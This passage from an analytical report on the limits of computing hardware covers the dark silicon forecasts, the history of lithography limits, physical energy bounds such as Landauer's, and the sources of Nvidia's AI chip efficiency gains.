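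For the core model, the group collected the performance and rated power of 152 real processors, from an early Pentium to a 2008 Intel design called Nehalem. From the 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm, it derived a curve showing the least power any core needed for a given score on a standard single-program benchmark. A second curve, fitted to core sizes measured on photographs of four chip designs, shows the least area for a given score. On these curves, doubling a core's score from 15 to 30 takes about twice the area but 2.7 times the power. The curves run from an Intel Atom core at 1.9 W to a Nehalem core at 31 W. The device model then shifts both curves for each later generation.

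The multicore model fills a chip with cores until something runs out. For N identical cores of performance q, each with area A(q) and power P(q),

N = min(area budget / A(q), power budget / P(q))

The group kept the area and power budgets of a four-core Nehalem chip, 111 mm² and 125 W for the cores alone. The search covered 100 core designs, along with conventional processors, GPU-like chips with many simple cores, and mixed designs like Hill and Marty's. The group calculated the speedup over the Nehalem chip, first with Amdahl's law alone and then with a fuller model that includes caches and memory.

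In the fuller model, a core spends part of its time working and the rest waiting for memory. If 30% of instructions access memory and each access adds an average wait of ten cycles, a core that would otherwise complete one instruction per cycle is busy only 1/(1 + 0.3 × 10), or a quarter, of the time. A GPU-like core stays busy during these waits by switching among many threads (independent streams of instructions), until the chip's connection to memory reaches capacity. The programs were the 12 in PARSEC, a set of highly parallel benchmarks, and their parallel share ranged from 75% to 99.99%.

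Most of the simplifications raised the chip's predicted performance. For instance, threads in the model never waited for each other, and the connections between cores caused no delay. When the group compared the model with a real four-processor machine and with simulated and real GPUs, the model overestimated performance in nearly every case, as a limit study should.

| Result at 8 nm | Roadmap | Conservative |
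|---|---|---|
| Average speedup, best conventional design | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Average speedup, best GPU-like design | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Speedup of the best single program | 46.6 | 10.9 |

With the roadmap's inputs, 21% of the core area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Dark silicon here means the part of the area budget that the best design leaves without working cores, either because the power budget is used up or because more cores would barely speed up the program.

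Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe the shortfall from the 32-fold target as "a nearly 24-fold gap", but this is the difference between the target and the forecast 7.9-fold speedup (32 − 7.9 = 24.1), not their ratio. The forecast chip is about four times slower than the target, or nearly nine times slower with the conservative inputs.

The 2011 paper and Esmaeilzadeh's interview with Muehlhauser give different yearly rates for the same 7.9-fold growth. The paper gives 16%, because the roadmap put the 8 nm generation in 2024. Esmaeilzadeh gave 23%, spreading the growth over ten years. The conservative case comes to 14% a year in both.

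To find out which limit mattered more, the group relaxed them one at a time. When it raised the parallel share of every program to 99% and kept power at 125 W, most programs reached a speedup of only about 15. When it instead raised the power budget to 500 W and left the programs unchanged, eight of the 12 gained no more than tenfold. Either limit alone would have kept chips well below the 32-fold target for most ordinary parallel programs.

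Nvidia already sold a graphics chip with 512 small cores, far more than the group had recommended, so the group also applied its method to ray tracing, a graphics calculation that can be split almost perfectly among cores. This test turned out to matter a great deal for AI. For ray tracing, the best modelled chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon.

### The forecast and the chips of 2024

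Processors did not reach the clock rates in the optimistic case. One worked example took an Intel core from 3.06 GHz to 11.78 GHz while its power fell from 15.6 W to 1.9 W. The 125 W budget then allows 67 such cores, which would fill about 43% of the area. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that experts agreed such efficiency was unlikely. Multiplying the Nehalem chip's 3.2 GHz by the roadmap's factor of 3.85 gives 12.3 GHz by 2024, and the conservative factor gives 4.3 GHz. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from late 2024, has a top speed of 3.7 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop chip of that year reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts on its best cores. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), a review of the whole field, had put processor clocks between 1 and 6 GHz, a range that was still nearly right ten years later.

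Core counts grew further than the averages in the study suggest. The study's best conventional designs typically had fewer than 64 cores. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) describes current processors with dozens of cores, and AMD's EPYC 9965 has 192. But the EPYC 9965 has a power rating of 500 W, four times the study's budget of 125 W. That budget would power about 48 of its cores, so the forecast was about right per watt.

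Manufacturers raised the power budget gradually. The fastest Nehalem chip was rated at 130 W. *Toward Extreme-Scale Processor Chips* (Torrellas, 2016) gives the example of a 2016 Intel chip with 72 cores that drew 260 W. By 2024, the rating of the largest server processors had doubled again. In their retrospective, Hill and Marty had written that no market could economically tolerate a repeated doubling of power. This has held for laptops and phones but not for data centres, where operators pay for stronger cooling when they get enough computing in return.

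Chip area grew too. The AMD processor's 192 cores sit on 12 separate pieces of silicon in one package. A model that fixes chip area at 111 mm² does not cover this arrangement. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, uses a single 814 mm² piece of silicon and draws up to 700 W.

How much these larger budgets help depends on the program. The table below uses Amdahl's law to compare 48 and 192 cores with the four cores of 2008. It assumes that each core is no faster than a Nehalem core and that memory never causes a delay.

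| Parallel share f | 48 cores (about 125 W) | 192 cores (about 500 W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 0.9999 | 12 | 47 |

Quadrupling the power barely speeds up a program that is 75% parallel but makes one that is 99.99% parallel run nearly four times as fast. The study's average of 7.9 covers programs across this range. If a modern core is also twice as fast as a Nehalem core, a program that is 95% parallel gains about 8-fold at 125 W and 10-fold at 500 W. This rough estimate suggests that ordinary parallel programs ended up near the study's optimistic ceiling, perhaps somewhat above it, and clearly above the conservative one. They reached these speedups without the roadmap's clock rates, so the cores must have improved in ways the model held fixed, doing more work per cycle and using less energy for it. A proper test would run the PARSEC programs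 on a modern chip limited to the original power and area.

Speed on a single core supports the pessimistic side more clearly. A blog post by Cadence, a company that makes chip-design software, describes a chart by Hennessy and Patterson in which yearly growth first dropped when Dennard scaling ended, then fell to 12% and finally to 2–3%. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the drop to 12% to Amdahl's law. In his slides, Hennessy dates the end of the multicore era to 2017. Server chips have gained many cores since then, but their owners mostly use the extra cores to serve more users at once.

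The prediction of dark silicon is harder to score, because no manufacturer sells a chip with half its area empty. Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that designers need not leave cores off. One alternative, which engineers call dim silicon, is to run more cores at a lower speed, and modern server chips do this. All 192 cores of the AMD processor can run together at 2.25 GHz, well below its top speed. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a 2014 review, predicted that power limits would soon keep 99% of the chip switched off, but server processors have stayed far below that share.

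Another option is to fill the space with specialised circuits and switch on only the ones in use, as Hardavellas (2012) proposed with a "sea of specialized cores". Phone chips partly adopted this approach, and Hill and Marty cite Apple's chips as an example of a trend they had missed, the move to many accelerators. Power did limit these designs, and manufacturers changed what they put on the chip as a result.

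The study's economic warning was wrong, at least on timing. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought new transistors might stop being worth their cost within three to five years, and that Moore's law could then end. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* still charts the law's progress with real processors up to 2024. Although additional transistors did little for a typical desktop program, manufacturers found buyers for them in phones, servers and accelerators.

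### The missing AI workload

Lu (2017) made the most direct criticism of the study from the field of AI in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*. He argued that the study confused a physical limit of semiconductors with Amdahl's law and declared the end of parallelism too early. He also argued that deep learning has plenty of parallelism, and that a chip for matrix multiplication can omit most of a conventional core and use the area for simple multiply-add units.

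The charge of confusion is unfair, since the group had varied power and parallelism separately and reported both results. Lu was right about the choice of programs. None of the 12 had the structure of a large neural network, and the ray-tracing test had already shown that the answer changes greatly when the work divides almost perfectly. He also thought the dark silicon limit would apply to GPUs, because they too have to support older software. That prediction did poorly, as GPUs with added matrix units became the main chips for training AI models.

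The H100 is a rough check on the ray-tracing result. It has 16,896 small arithmetic cores, or about 3,000 per 125 W, which is the same order of magnitude as the study's 4,864. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two kinds of core differ in design. But the H100 also runs below 2 GHz, as expected for a chip with plenty of parallel work and too little power. The study's formula describes the H100 reasonably well once the workload and budgets change.

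Esmaeilzadeh partly anticipated this. In 2013 he told Muehlhauser that his group was designing accelerators called neural processing units, which replace a frequently used piece of an ordinary program with a small neural network that computes an approximate answer. He hoped to make general-purpose computing more efficient by tolerating small errors. But neural networks themselves became a very large workload, and companies built chips to run them directly.

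For such chips, the sequential share of the program hardly matters on a single chip, and the ceiling depends on energy per operation and on how much power the buyer will supply. A formula model can't determine either, so Esmaeilzadeh's group took energy per operation from an industry roadmap and a colleague's predictions, and assumed that power would stay at 125 W.

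## Limits derived from physics

Since the early 1960s, researchers have used physics to calculate how small transistors can become and how little energy each operation can use, without relying on a roadmap. They start from facts such as the limit on how finely light can print circuits and the heat a processor must release when it discards information.

Most of these limits are calculated from engineering practice as well as the laws of physics. The laws do not change, which makes these limits look safer than simulated ones, but the engineering numbers have changed. In the late 1970s, experts overestimated the smallest feature that light could print by a factor of at least six. The minimum energy for erasing a bit has held, but chips use so much more energy that it barely constrains them. A 2023 estimate for conventional processors is more useful for forecasting, and leaves room for a roughly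 200-fold gain in efficiency, with a wide margin of error.

### The predicted end of optical lithography

In optical lithography, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist) and projects the image of a template (the mask) onto it. Developing the wafer removes the exposed resist, and the remaining pattern guides the next processing step. In the early 1990s a wafer could go through this cycle twenty times. Lithography machines in the late 1960s printed features of 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). By 1994 they printed features well below 1 micrometre, and the price of a machine had risen from a few thousand dollars to two or three million.

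From 1977 on, industry experts predicted that optical lithography was near its limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning, which starts from a standard formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is the size of the smallest feature, so lower is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including resist quality and process control.

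The experts put k₁ at about 1 and the largest practical aperture at about 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres (0.436 micrometres), which gives a limit of 0.436/0.167, or 2.6 micrometres. The shortest wavelength the experts thought practical was about 240 nanometres, which gives 1.44 micrometres, and this became the predicted limit. Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but van Schoot, Lok and colleagues list the i-line at 365 nanometres in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*. At that wavelength the limit would have been 2.2 micrometres, and the forecast would have been even further off.

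A larger lens was the obvious alternative to a shorter wavelength, but it makes focusing harder. The depth of focus is the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Henderson sets k₂ at 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

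depth of focus / resolution = k₂ / (k₁ × numerical aperture)

The ratio of depth of focus to resolution does not depend on wavelength. Manufacturers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution, which, with k₁ = 1, requires a numerical aperture of at most 0.5/3, or 0.167. With the aperture limited, a shorter wavelength seemed the only way to get finer resolution, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace optical lithography before 1990.

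All the assumptions about the lens failed within about ten years. The aperture of 0.167 suited the dominant machines of 1974 to 1980, which formed the image with mirrors and could hardly exceed it. Machines with glass lenses, which appeared in 1978, could use larger apertures. Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and made a series of advances in lens design that Western companies took years to match. Chip manufacturers also learned to work with less margin for error, and by 1994 the leading ones accepted a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. By the formula above, a ratio of depth of focus to resolution of 1:1 instead of 3:1 allows an aperture of 0.5.

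Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory. Applying these changes one after another at a fixed wavelength of 240 nanometres gives the following limits.

| Assumptions | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|
| Aperture 0.167, k₁ = 1 (the forecast) | 1.44 |
| Aperture 0.43, k₁ = 1 | 0.56 |
| Aperture 0.50, k₁ = 1 | 0.48 |
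| Aperture 0.50, k₁ = 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Aperture 0.50, k₁ = 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit fell sixfold while the wavelength and the formula stayed the same, so the error came entirely from the numbers the experts put into the formula. By 1994 they had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years.

An error of this size matters because features shrink slowly. The industry reduced them by a factor of about 1.43 every three years, so shrinking them from 1.44 to 0.2 micrometres takes about 17 years.

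### Why experts took current practice for physics

Henderson had unusually good evidence for a study of failed forecasts. She collected research spending and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she interviewed more than 100 people, including, where possible, the senior design engineer of each project. She then corrected her draft histories with help from people who knew the companies well.

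Her explanation is that the experts had spent years making small improvements to one design. Facts about the lenses, the resists and the users became so familiar that nobody examined them, and people mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The formula made this mistake easy because an assumption about what customers would tolerate entered it as a number, just as the wavelength did.

The arithmetic in this account is easy to check and reproduces the published limits. Its explanation of the forecasters' reasoning is harder to verify, because the interviews took place about ten years after the first predictions. By then everybody knew the predictions had failed, and people may have remembered their reasoning differently as a result. The aperture limit was a reasonable description of the machines in use in 1977, but it was a mistake to apply it to machines that nobody had built yet.

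Beliefs about a limit can also affect whether it holds, because they direct investment. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but this did not produce a replacement for optical lithography in time, partly because optical machines kept improving. The first X-ray machines had to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they would have needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. X-ray masks also had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger.

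It is less clear how much this case shows about other limits. Henderson chose lithography because its predicted limits had kept failing, and most of the similar technologies she mentions, such as iceboxes, steam locomotives, gas lighting and the disk drives studied by Clayton Christensen, also improved more than people expected. She mentions one exception, the piston engine, whose limits aerospace engineers foresaw from basic physics before the jet engine replaced it. These cases can show how a predicted limit fails, but estimating how often such forecasts succeed would require a sample of technologies chosen without knowing the outcome, and her study does not attempt such an estimate.

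### Water, double patterning and extreme ultraviolet

The 0.2-micrometre limit also failed. By 2010 manufacturers were printing 45-nanometre features with ultraviolet light and lenses. Writing in Optics & Photonics News that year, Mordechai Rothschild of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory attributed the improvement to changes in all three quantities in the formula. Over 20 years, the wavelength had fallen from 365 to 193 nanometres, the aperture had risen from 0.5 to 1.35, and k₁ had fallen from 0.7 to 0.27.

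The numerical aperture of a lithography lens cannot exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. Air has an index of 1, so an aperture of 1.35 is impossible in air. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the Dutch company developed lithography machines in 2003 that project the light through a layer of water, which has an index of 1.44 at this wavelength. The limit for air still holds, but it does not apply to these machines.

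Rothschild quotes an expert who wrote in 2002 that a new kind of lithography would be necessary for 45-nanometre chips "[w]ithout some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, was such an invention, so the statement was correct. Like Wall's proviso about instruction-level parallelism, it made clear what the limit depended on, but it did not help readers judge whether the invention would come.

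The formula also sets a firmer limit, because k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, a value ASML gives as the physical limit. Below it, the lens collects too little of the diffracted light to form an image of closely spaced lines. Manufacturers have approached this value but not passed it. Goossens, in *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* (2026), puts k₁ at just below 0.30 for the most demanding layers printed with 193-nanometre light. With water and an aperture of 1.35, the minimum k₁ gives a limit of 0.25 × 193/1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

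Manufacturers got around this floor by using several steps to make one pattern. Double patterning interleaves two sets of lines, making the finished pattern twice as fine as either set. Rothschild reports an effective k₁ of 0.15 from one such method. The extra steps turned a physical limit into an economic one in this case. A "7 nm" chip needs up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine on a newer type of machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

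Igor Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, uses this history to argue that "some limits are formulated to be broken". He calculated that 193-nanometre light should not have been able to print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, yet manufacturers used it for the "14 nm" generation. This comparison exaggerates how far they exceeded the limit, because 69 nanometres is close to the smallest distance at which a pattern can repeat, and the lines themselves can be half as wide. The names of chip generations are also a poor guide to feature size. An ASML machine sold for the "2 nm" generation prints 13-nanometre features in one exposure.

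Some attempts to extend optical lithography failed. Between 1997 and 2003 the industry made much progress towards 157-nanometre light, then abandoned it because of problems with materials and the cost of growing crystals for the lenses. Engineers also looked for liquids with a higher refractive index than water, but the suitable ones reached only about 1.65, too small a gain to justify the investment. In both cases people had expected the last successful step to work again. Rothschild warned in 2010 against making the same assumption about double patterning.

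The eventual replacement uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to that of X-rays. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the cost of developing EUV at more than €6 billion over 17 years. The company's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, and its newest ones, called High NA, have one of 0.55.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (nm) |
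|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1 | 1,440 |
| Ultraviolet light through water, 2010 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

The newest machines print features 180 times smaller than the predicted limit. The shorter wavelength contributes a factor of 18, and the larger aperture and lower k₁ contribute a factor of about 3 each. Experts in the late 1970s were therefore right that large further gains would need much shorter wavelengths. But EUV entered volume production only in the late 2010s, about 30 years after they expected a successor, and older machines still print most layers of an advanced chip.

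At an aperture of 0.55, the k₁ floor limits a single exposure to features of about 6 nanometres or larger, so this route leaves little room for further shrinking. Practical limits are tighter because the resist and the later etching steps also blur the pattern. The Belgian research centre imec reports in *High NA EUV lithography* (2026) that it printed 8-nanometre lines in resist in 2024, but that the metal lines it made in 2025 were 9 to 10 nanometres wide. In July 2026 ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was selling processors with some layers printed on 0.55-aperture machines. According to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, will use these machines from 2030, although they cost about $400 million each, twice as much as standard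 EUV machines. Engineers are also studying an aperture of 0.75, which would lower the floor to 4.5 nanometres.

### Atoms and leaking current

The size of atoms limits how small a transistor can be, even with better lithography. Silicon's crystal structure repeats about every 0.5 nanometres, so an 8-nanometre line is only about 16 crystal cells wide. Some GPU performance forecasts use this kind of limit as a ceiling.

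Transistors begin to fail well before that point. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), Hoeneisen and Mead calculated how small a transistor could be before it failed in one of two ways. A thin insulating layer separates the silicon from the gate, the electrode that switches the current. If the electric field across this layer is too strong, the insulation breaks down. If the two ends of the transistor are too close together, current flows between them even when the gate is off. Both effects depend on voltage as well as size, so the minimum size changes with the voltage.

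By the early 2010s the insulating layer in transistors had shrunk to about half a nanometre, or a few atoms. At this thickness a few missing atoms can change how the transistor behaves, and current leaks through the layer. Manufacturers stopped thinning the layer and instead raised the silicon into a narrow fin and wrapped the gate around it to give the gate better control of the current. The atomic limit on thickness remained, but the new shape allowed transistors to keep shrinking for several more generations.

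Fin-shaped transistors also proved a forecast about leakage wrong. Leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power when features measured 1 micrometre to about 10% at 100 nanometres. In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. In measurements from 2014, its share was below 2%. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show the fin's effect in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. A chip with 80 billion older transistors, each leaking 10 billionths of an ampere at 0.65 volts, would lose 520 watts. With the leakage typical of fin-shaped transistors, it would lose about 0.01 watts.

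Leakage still limits how far the voltage can fall. At room temperature, an ideal conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. This minimum depends on temperature and on how these transistors work, so better lithography cannot reduce it. Physicists derived a theoretical minimum supply voltage of 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex circuits to work reliably. Estimates of the practical minimum range from 0.2 to 0.5 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in use today. Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut it by a factor of about 12, but the transistors would switch more slowly.

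### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived a floor that does not depend on transistors at all. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit may be in either of two states. After someone resets it to 0, it is in one. Its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means that they receive heat of at least

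kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Ordinary logic discards bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possibilities for the inputs. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid this loss. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, Scientific American, 1985) explains the idea. A reversible computer uses gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. It copies the answer, then runs the whole calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. Such a machine has no minimum energy per operation if it runs slowly enough. Landauer's bound therefore applies only when a computer erases information, which is avoidable in principle. Small superconducting circuits had operated below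 this bound at 4 kelvin by the time Markov reviewed the field, but nobody had found a way to scale them up.

Current hardware operates far above Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough energy to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's bound, but a multiplication needs to switch only hundreds or thousands of transistors.

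Markov calls a limit "tight" if it obstructs the long-term improvement of something that matters, and "loose" if it is too far away to do so. He cites two calculations from basic physics under which Moore's law could continue for another 150 and 600 years. The industry's own roadmap in 2014 projected only 10 to 20 more years, because engineering and cost would limit progress before basic physics did.

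Markov reviewed dozens of limits and found one that he considered reasonably tight, a limit based on signal speed that David Fisher published in 1988. Suppose a calculation that takes T steps on one processor is spread over a flat grid of processors. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t, so about t² of them can contribute, each doing at most t steps of work. The total work is then at most about t³, so t must be at least about the cube root of T. For a calculation of 10¹² steps, the minimum is about 10,000 steps, however many processors the grid has. Stacking the processors in three dimensions changes the cube root to a fourth root and lowers the minimum to about 1,000 steps.

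Fisher's argument leaves out constant factors, so these numbers show only how the limit grows with the size of the problem. The argument does limit Gustafson's scaled speedups, which assume that work divides among any number of processors without delay. When a limit blocks progress, Markov advises identifying its assumptions, which is how engineers got past the limits on lens aperture and on the thickness of the insulating layer. But deciding whether a limit is tight depends on a judgement about future engineering, and Markov's own forecast for dark silicon was wrong.

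### How efficient conventional chips can get

For AI, the most useful physical ceiling would be one on the energy that an arithmetic operation takes in the kind of chip companies actually build. Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the ceiling for such chips by adding two costs, the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

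E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

They gave each quantity a range instead of a single value.

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's bound, raised for reliability |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier, plus overhead |
| C, capacitance of wire per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value, and a tenfold improvement |
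| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Leakage, and the industry's roadmap |

The lower figure for N comes from counting the transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. The upper figure allows for the circuits that real chips also need to control the multipliers. The capacitance of wires stayed almost constant from 2007 to 2022, so assuming a tenfold improvement is generous. The paper gives Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. This error has little effect, because the range for Q spans a factor of more than 30.

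Putting the logarithmic midpoint of every range into the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and slightly more for the wires, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in total. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the result for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations on 4-bit numbers per joule. This is lower than the midpoint result because in most draws one of the two energies is well above its midpoint and dominates the sum. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

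The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower than for 4-bit numbers, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000, with an even chance that improvement stops before a factor of about 200.

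Chips in 2026 are still far from these limits. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power used by the rest of the building.

| Number format | H100 chip (per joule) | Rubin data centre (per joule) | CMOS ceiling (per joule) | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 180 times |
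| 4-bit | not supported | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 340 times |

The comparison slightly favours the H100, because its figure covers only the chip, while Rubin's includes networks, cooling and ordinary processors. There is therefore less room to improve on Rubin at the chip level than the table shows. Most of the gain from the H100 to Rubin comes from using shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit operations on the H100 to 4-bit operations on Rubin raises the number of operations per joule tenfold, but developers cannot keep shortening numbers this way many more times, since a number needs at least one bit.

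In 2005 Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, calculated that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Rubin's specifications imply about 13 billion, even counting the whole data centre's energy use and although its designers optimised the chip for much shorter numbers. The comparison shows that a ceiling tied to current technology can be out of date within 20 years, though it does not refute Frank's figure, which applied only to 2005 technology.

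Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by allowing for large improvements in transistors and wires. Their ceiling still assumes a digital chip that stores information as electric charge, erases bits, and keeps memory separate from arithmetic. Reversible logic, optical connections or computing inside the memory could each exceed it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the 200-fold figure for current technology and allows for about a millionfold gain from chips that approach Landauer's bound. A millionfold gain over the H100 would leave each 16-bit operation with enough energy to erase about 250 bits, roughly what a multiplier with no overhead would need.

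Other simplifications make the ceiling too high. The formula mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic unit, but AI chips also spend a lot of energy moving data. By the paper's figures, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, over 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. Designers can reduce the memory energy per operation by reusing each number many times once it is on the chip, but they cannot eliminate it. Real systems will therefore probably level off somewhat below the estimate unless memory improves as well.

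Energy is not yet the main cost of AI computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chips were free, the cost of computing would fall only elevenfold, because the electricity would still have to be paid for. Any further reduction would require better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

The ceiling also implies a latest possible end date for growth in training compute, much as Moore's calculation about world output did for the semiconductor industry. At the 16-bit ceiling, a year of the world's primary energy use would power about 10³⁵ FLOP. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 and growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run would reach that total in about 14 years, around 2040. Growth at this rate must stop by then unless the estimate's assumptions no longer apply to new chips,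 and shortages of power or money would almost certainly stop it sooner.

When energy efficiency levels off depends on how fast chips improve. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, chips would reach the ceiling, a 207-fold gain over the 2022 H100, in about 15 years, in the late 2030s. The fivefold uncertainty in the ceiling moves this date by about five years either way. Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs working with 32-bit numbers, which would delay the date to the early 2040s.

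## What measured AI chips show

Researchers study chips already sold to learn how fast, and by what means, future chips will approach the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated. They divide past gains among their sources and ask which sources engineers can use again.

By Nvidia's count, its best AI chip in 2024 was about 5,000 times as fast as its best in 2012. Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three. Most of the rest came from storing numbers in fewer bits and from adding circuits for matrix multiplication, both of which have much less room left for improvement. Studies from 2019 and 2022 projected ceilings from chip data, but neither modelled these sources of improvement together. The 2022 forecast is holding for 32-bit arithmetic, though AI now relies mainly on numbers with fewer bits.

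### The sources of Nvidia's gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of the performance gain in Nvidia's chips. His 2023 Hot Chips slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compare the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

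| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | Two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Almost used up |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | Only if models work with more zeros |
| More silicon per package | 1 | 2 | Yes, at extra cost and power |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

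Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and to move. The energy of a multiplication scales with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 4 cuts it about 64-fold. The energy needed to move a number scales only in proportion to the number of bits, so the same change cuts it 8-fold. Dally's factor of 32 lies between the two.

Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. On the 45-nanometre process that Dally uses for comparison, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A single multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations and uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Counting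 a multiply-and-add as two operations, the total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. Nvidia calls the circuits that do this tensor cores.

Sparsity exploits the many weights in a trained network that are close to zero. The developer sets two of every four weights to zero and retrains the others, and the chip then skips the zeros. Nvidia counts the skipped operations in its peak rates. Dally's slides for a 2022 talk to the ACM, a society for computing professionals, list the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity and 1,248 trillion with it, and his chart uses the higher figure.

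Dally uses performance per watt to estimate the contribution of smaller transistors. In a 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* in Singapore, he pointed out that the names of the manufacturing processes, "28 nanometre" and "4 nanometre", suggest a sevenfold improvement. But the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the more important dimension, shrank slightly less than threefold.

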